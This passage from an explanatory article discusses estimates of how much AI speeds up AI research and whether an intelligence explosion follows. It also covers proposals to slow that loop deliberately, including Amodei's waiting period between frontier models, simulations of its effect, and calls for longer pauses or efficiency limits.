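The extrapolation starts from her labour uplift of about 10, so it relies on all the assumptions behind that figure, such as experiment compute having stayed on its old trend. It also assumes that AI's help will keep growing faster than research gets harder.

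A simple calculation shows how much that last assumption matters. Suppose a company is progressing at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles again each time its models improve by what used to be a year's worth of progress. The next year's worth takes six months, the one after that three months, then six weeks, and the total never reaches a full year. If the pace doubles only after every two years' worth of progress, the total approaches two years instead. If the pace doesn't rise at all, ten years' worth of progress takes five years.

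Anthropic's recent record fits the middle case best. Davidson estimates that its models made about two years' worth of progress while the company's pace doubled. But that is only one doubling, and nobody knows whether the next will be as easy.

Tadepalli disputes the starting point. Using a model by Ryan Greenblatt, he calculates that if AI made each researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic should rather lose 98 percent of its researchers, or 91 percent of its experiment compute, than give up frontier AI. He doubts that Anthropic's staff would agree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40 percent of their team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computing power, to keep the newest models. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times for each researcher and 1.10 to 1.12 times for overall progress.

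Researchers answering the OpenAI question compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, though, so their answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. They also come from a different company. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be slightly higher than the survey implies. He also argues that Google DeepMind caught up with its rivals in 2026, although its internal models were probably weaker. If AI's help were already decisive, the company with the best internal models should have increased its lead.

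Davidson's position lies between Cotra's and Naam's. The METR report convinced him that each gain in capability produces much more research labour than he had thought. He became only slightly more confident that extra labour overcomes a shortage of chips, and a little more confident that extra effort brings better AI. He now considers an intelligence explosion more likely, but thinks it "could still go either way". He adds that automating research would make progress much faster even if progress never began to accelerate by itself.

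### Slowing the loop on purpose

People could also deliberately slow the loop. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes that they won't slow it much. In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called on companies to slow down, adding that "progress will still seem fast" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation, including a rule that would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build the next.

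Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. During those two weeks, it will not use a frontier-advancing model for research on making future models more capable. According to Parekh, it is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei's description of the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". But a waiting period mainly lengthens each round of the loop, which makes it more like the delayed neutrons in Fermi's pile than a control rod, which lowers k, the gain from each round. The wait would slow a runaway loop but probably wouldn't stop the runaway.

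Gould and Bostock added the wait to the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait postponed it by 37 days. The delay is small because researchers spend the wait working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei had written in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The 60-day wait adds about a third of a year in this simulation.

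In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks the voluntary version of the wait is far too short. He assumes for the sake of argument that the loop needs six more generations of models once it takes off. Even if every wait lasted the full 14 days, six would add only 84 days.

Other measures would reduce the gain from each round. Tadepalli suggests limiting efficiency progress, because in his model no acceleration can last if efficiency returns stay at or below 1, however fast capability improves. On his central estimate, cutting those returns by about 6 percent would be enough. If the true figure were 1.89, as estimated for language models, the cut would have to be 47 percent. Regulators would also have to measure efficiency inside the companies, and outsiders now see little of it. GovAI proposes a speed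 limit on capability itself, along with monitoring of high-stakes experiments and a way to shut them down.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland and his colleagues call Amodei's plan a step in the right direction but want a much longer slowdown. They think making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. They would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time for negotiations. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland's group would resume development, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.
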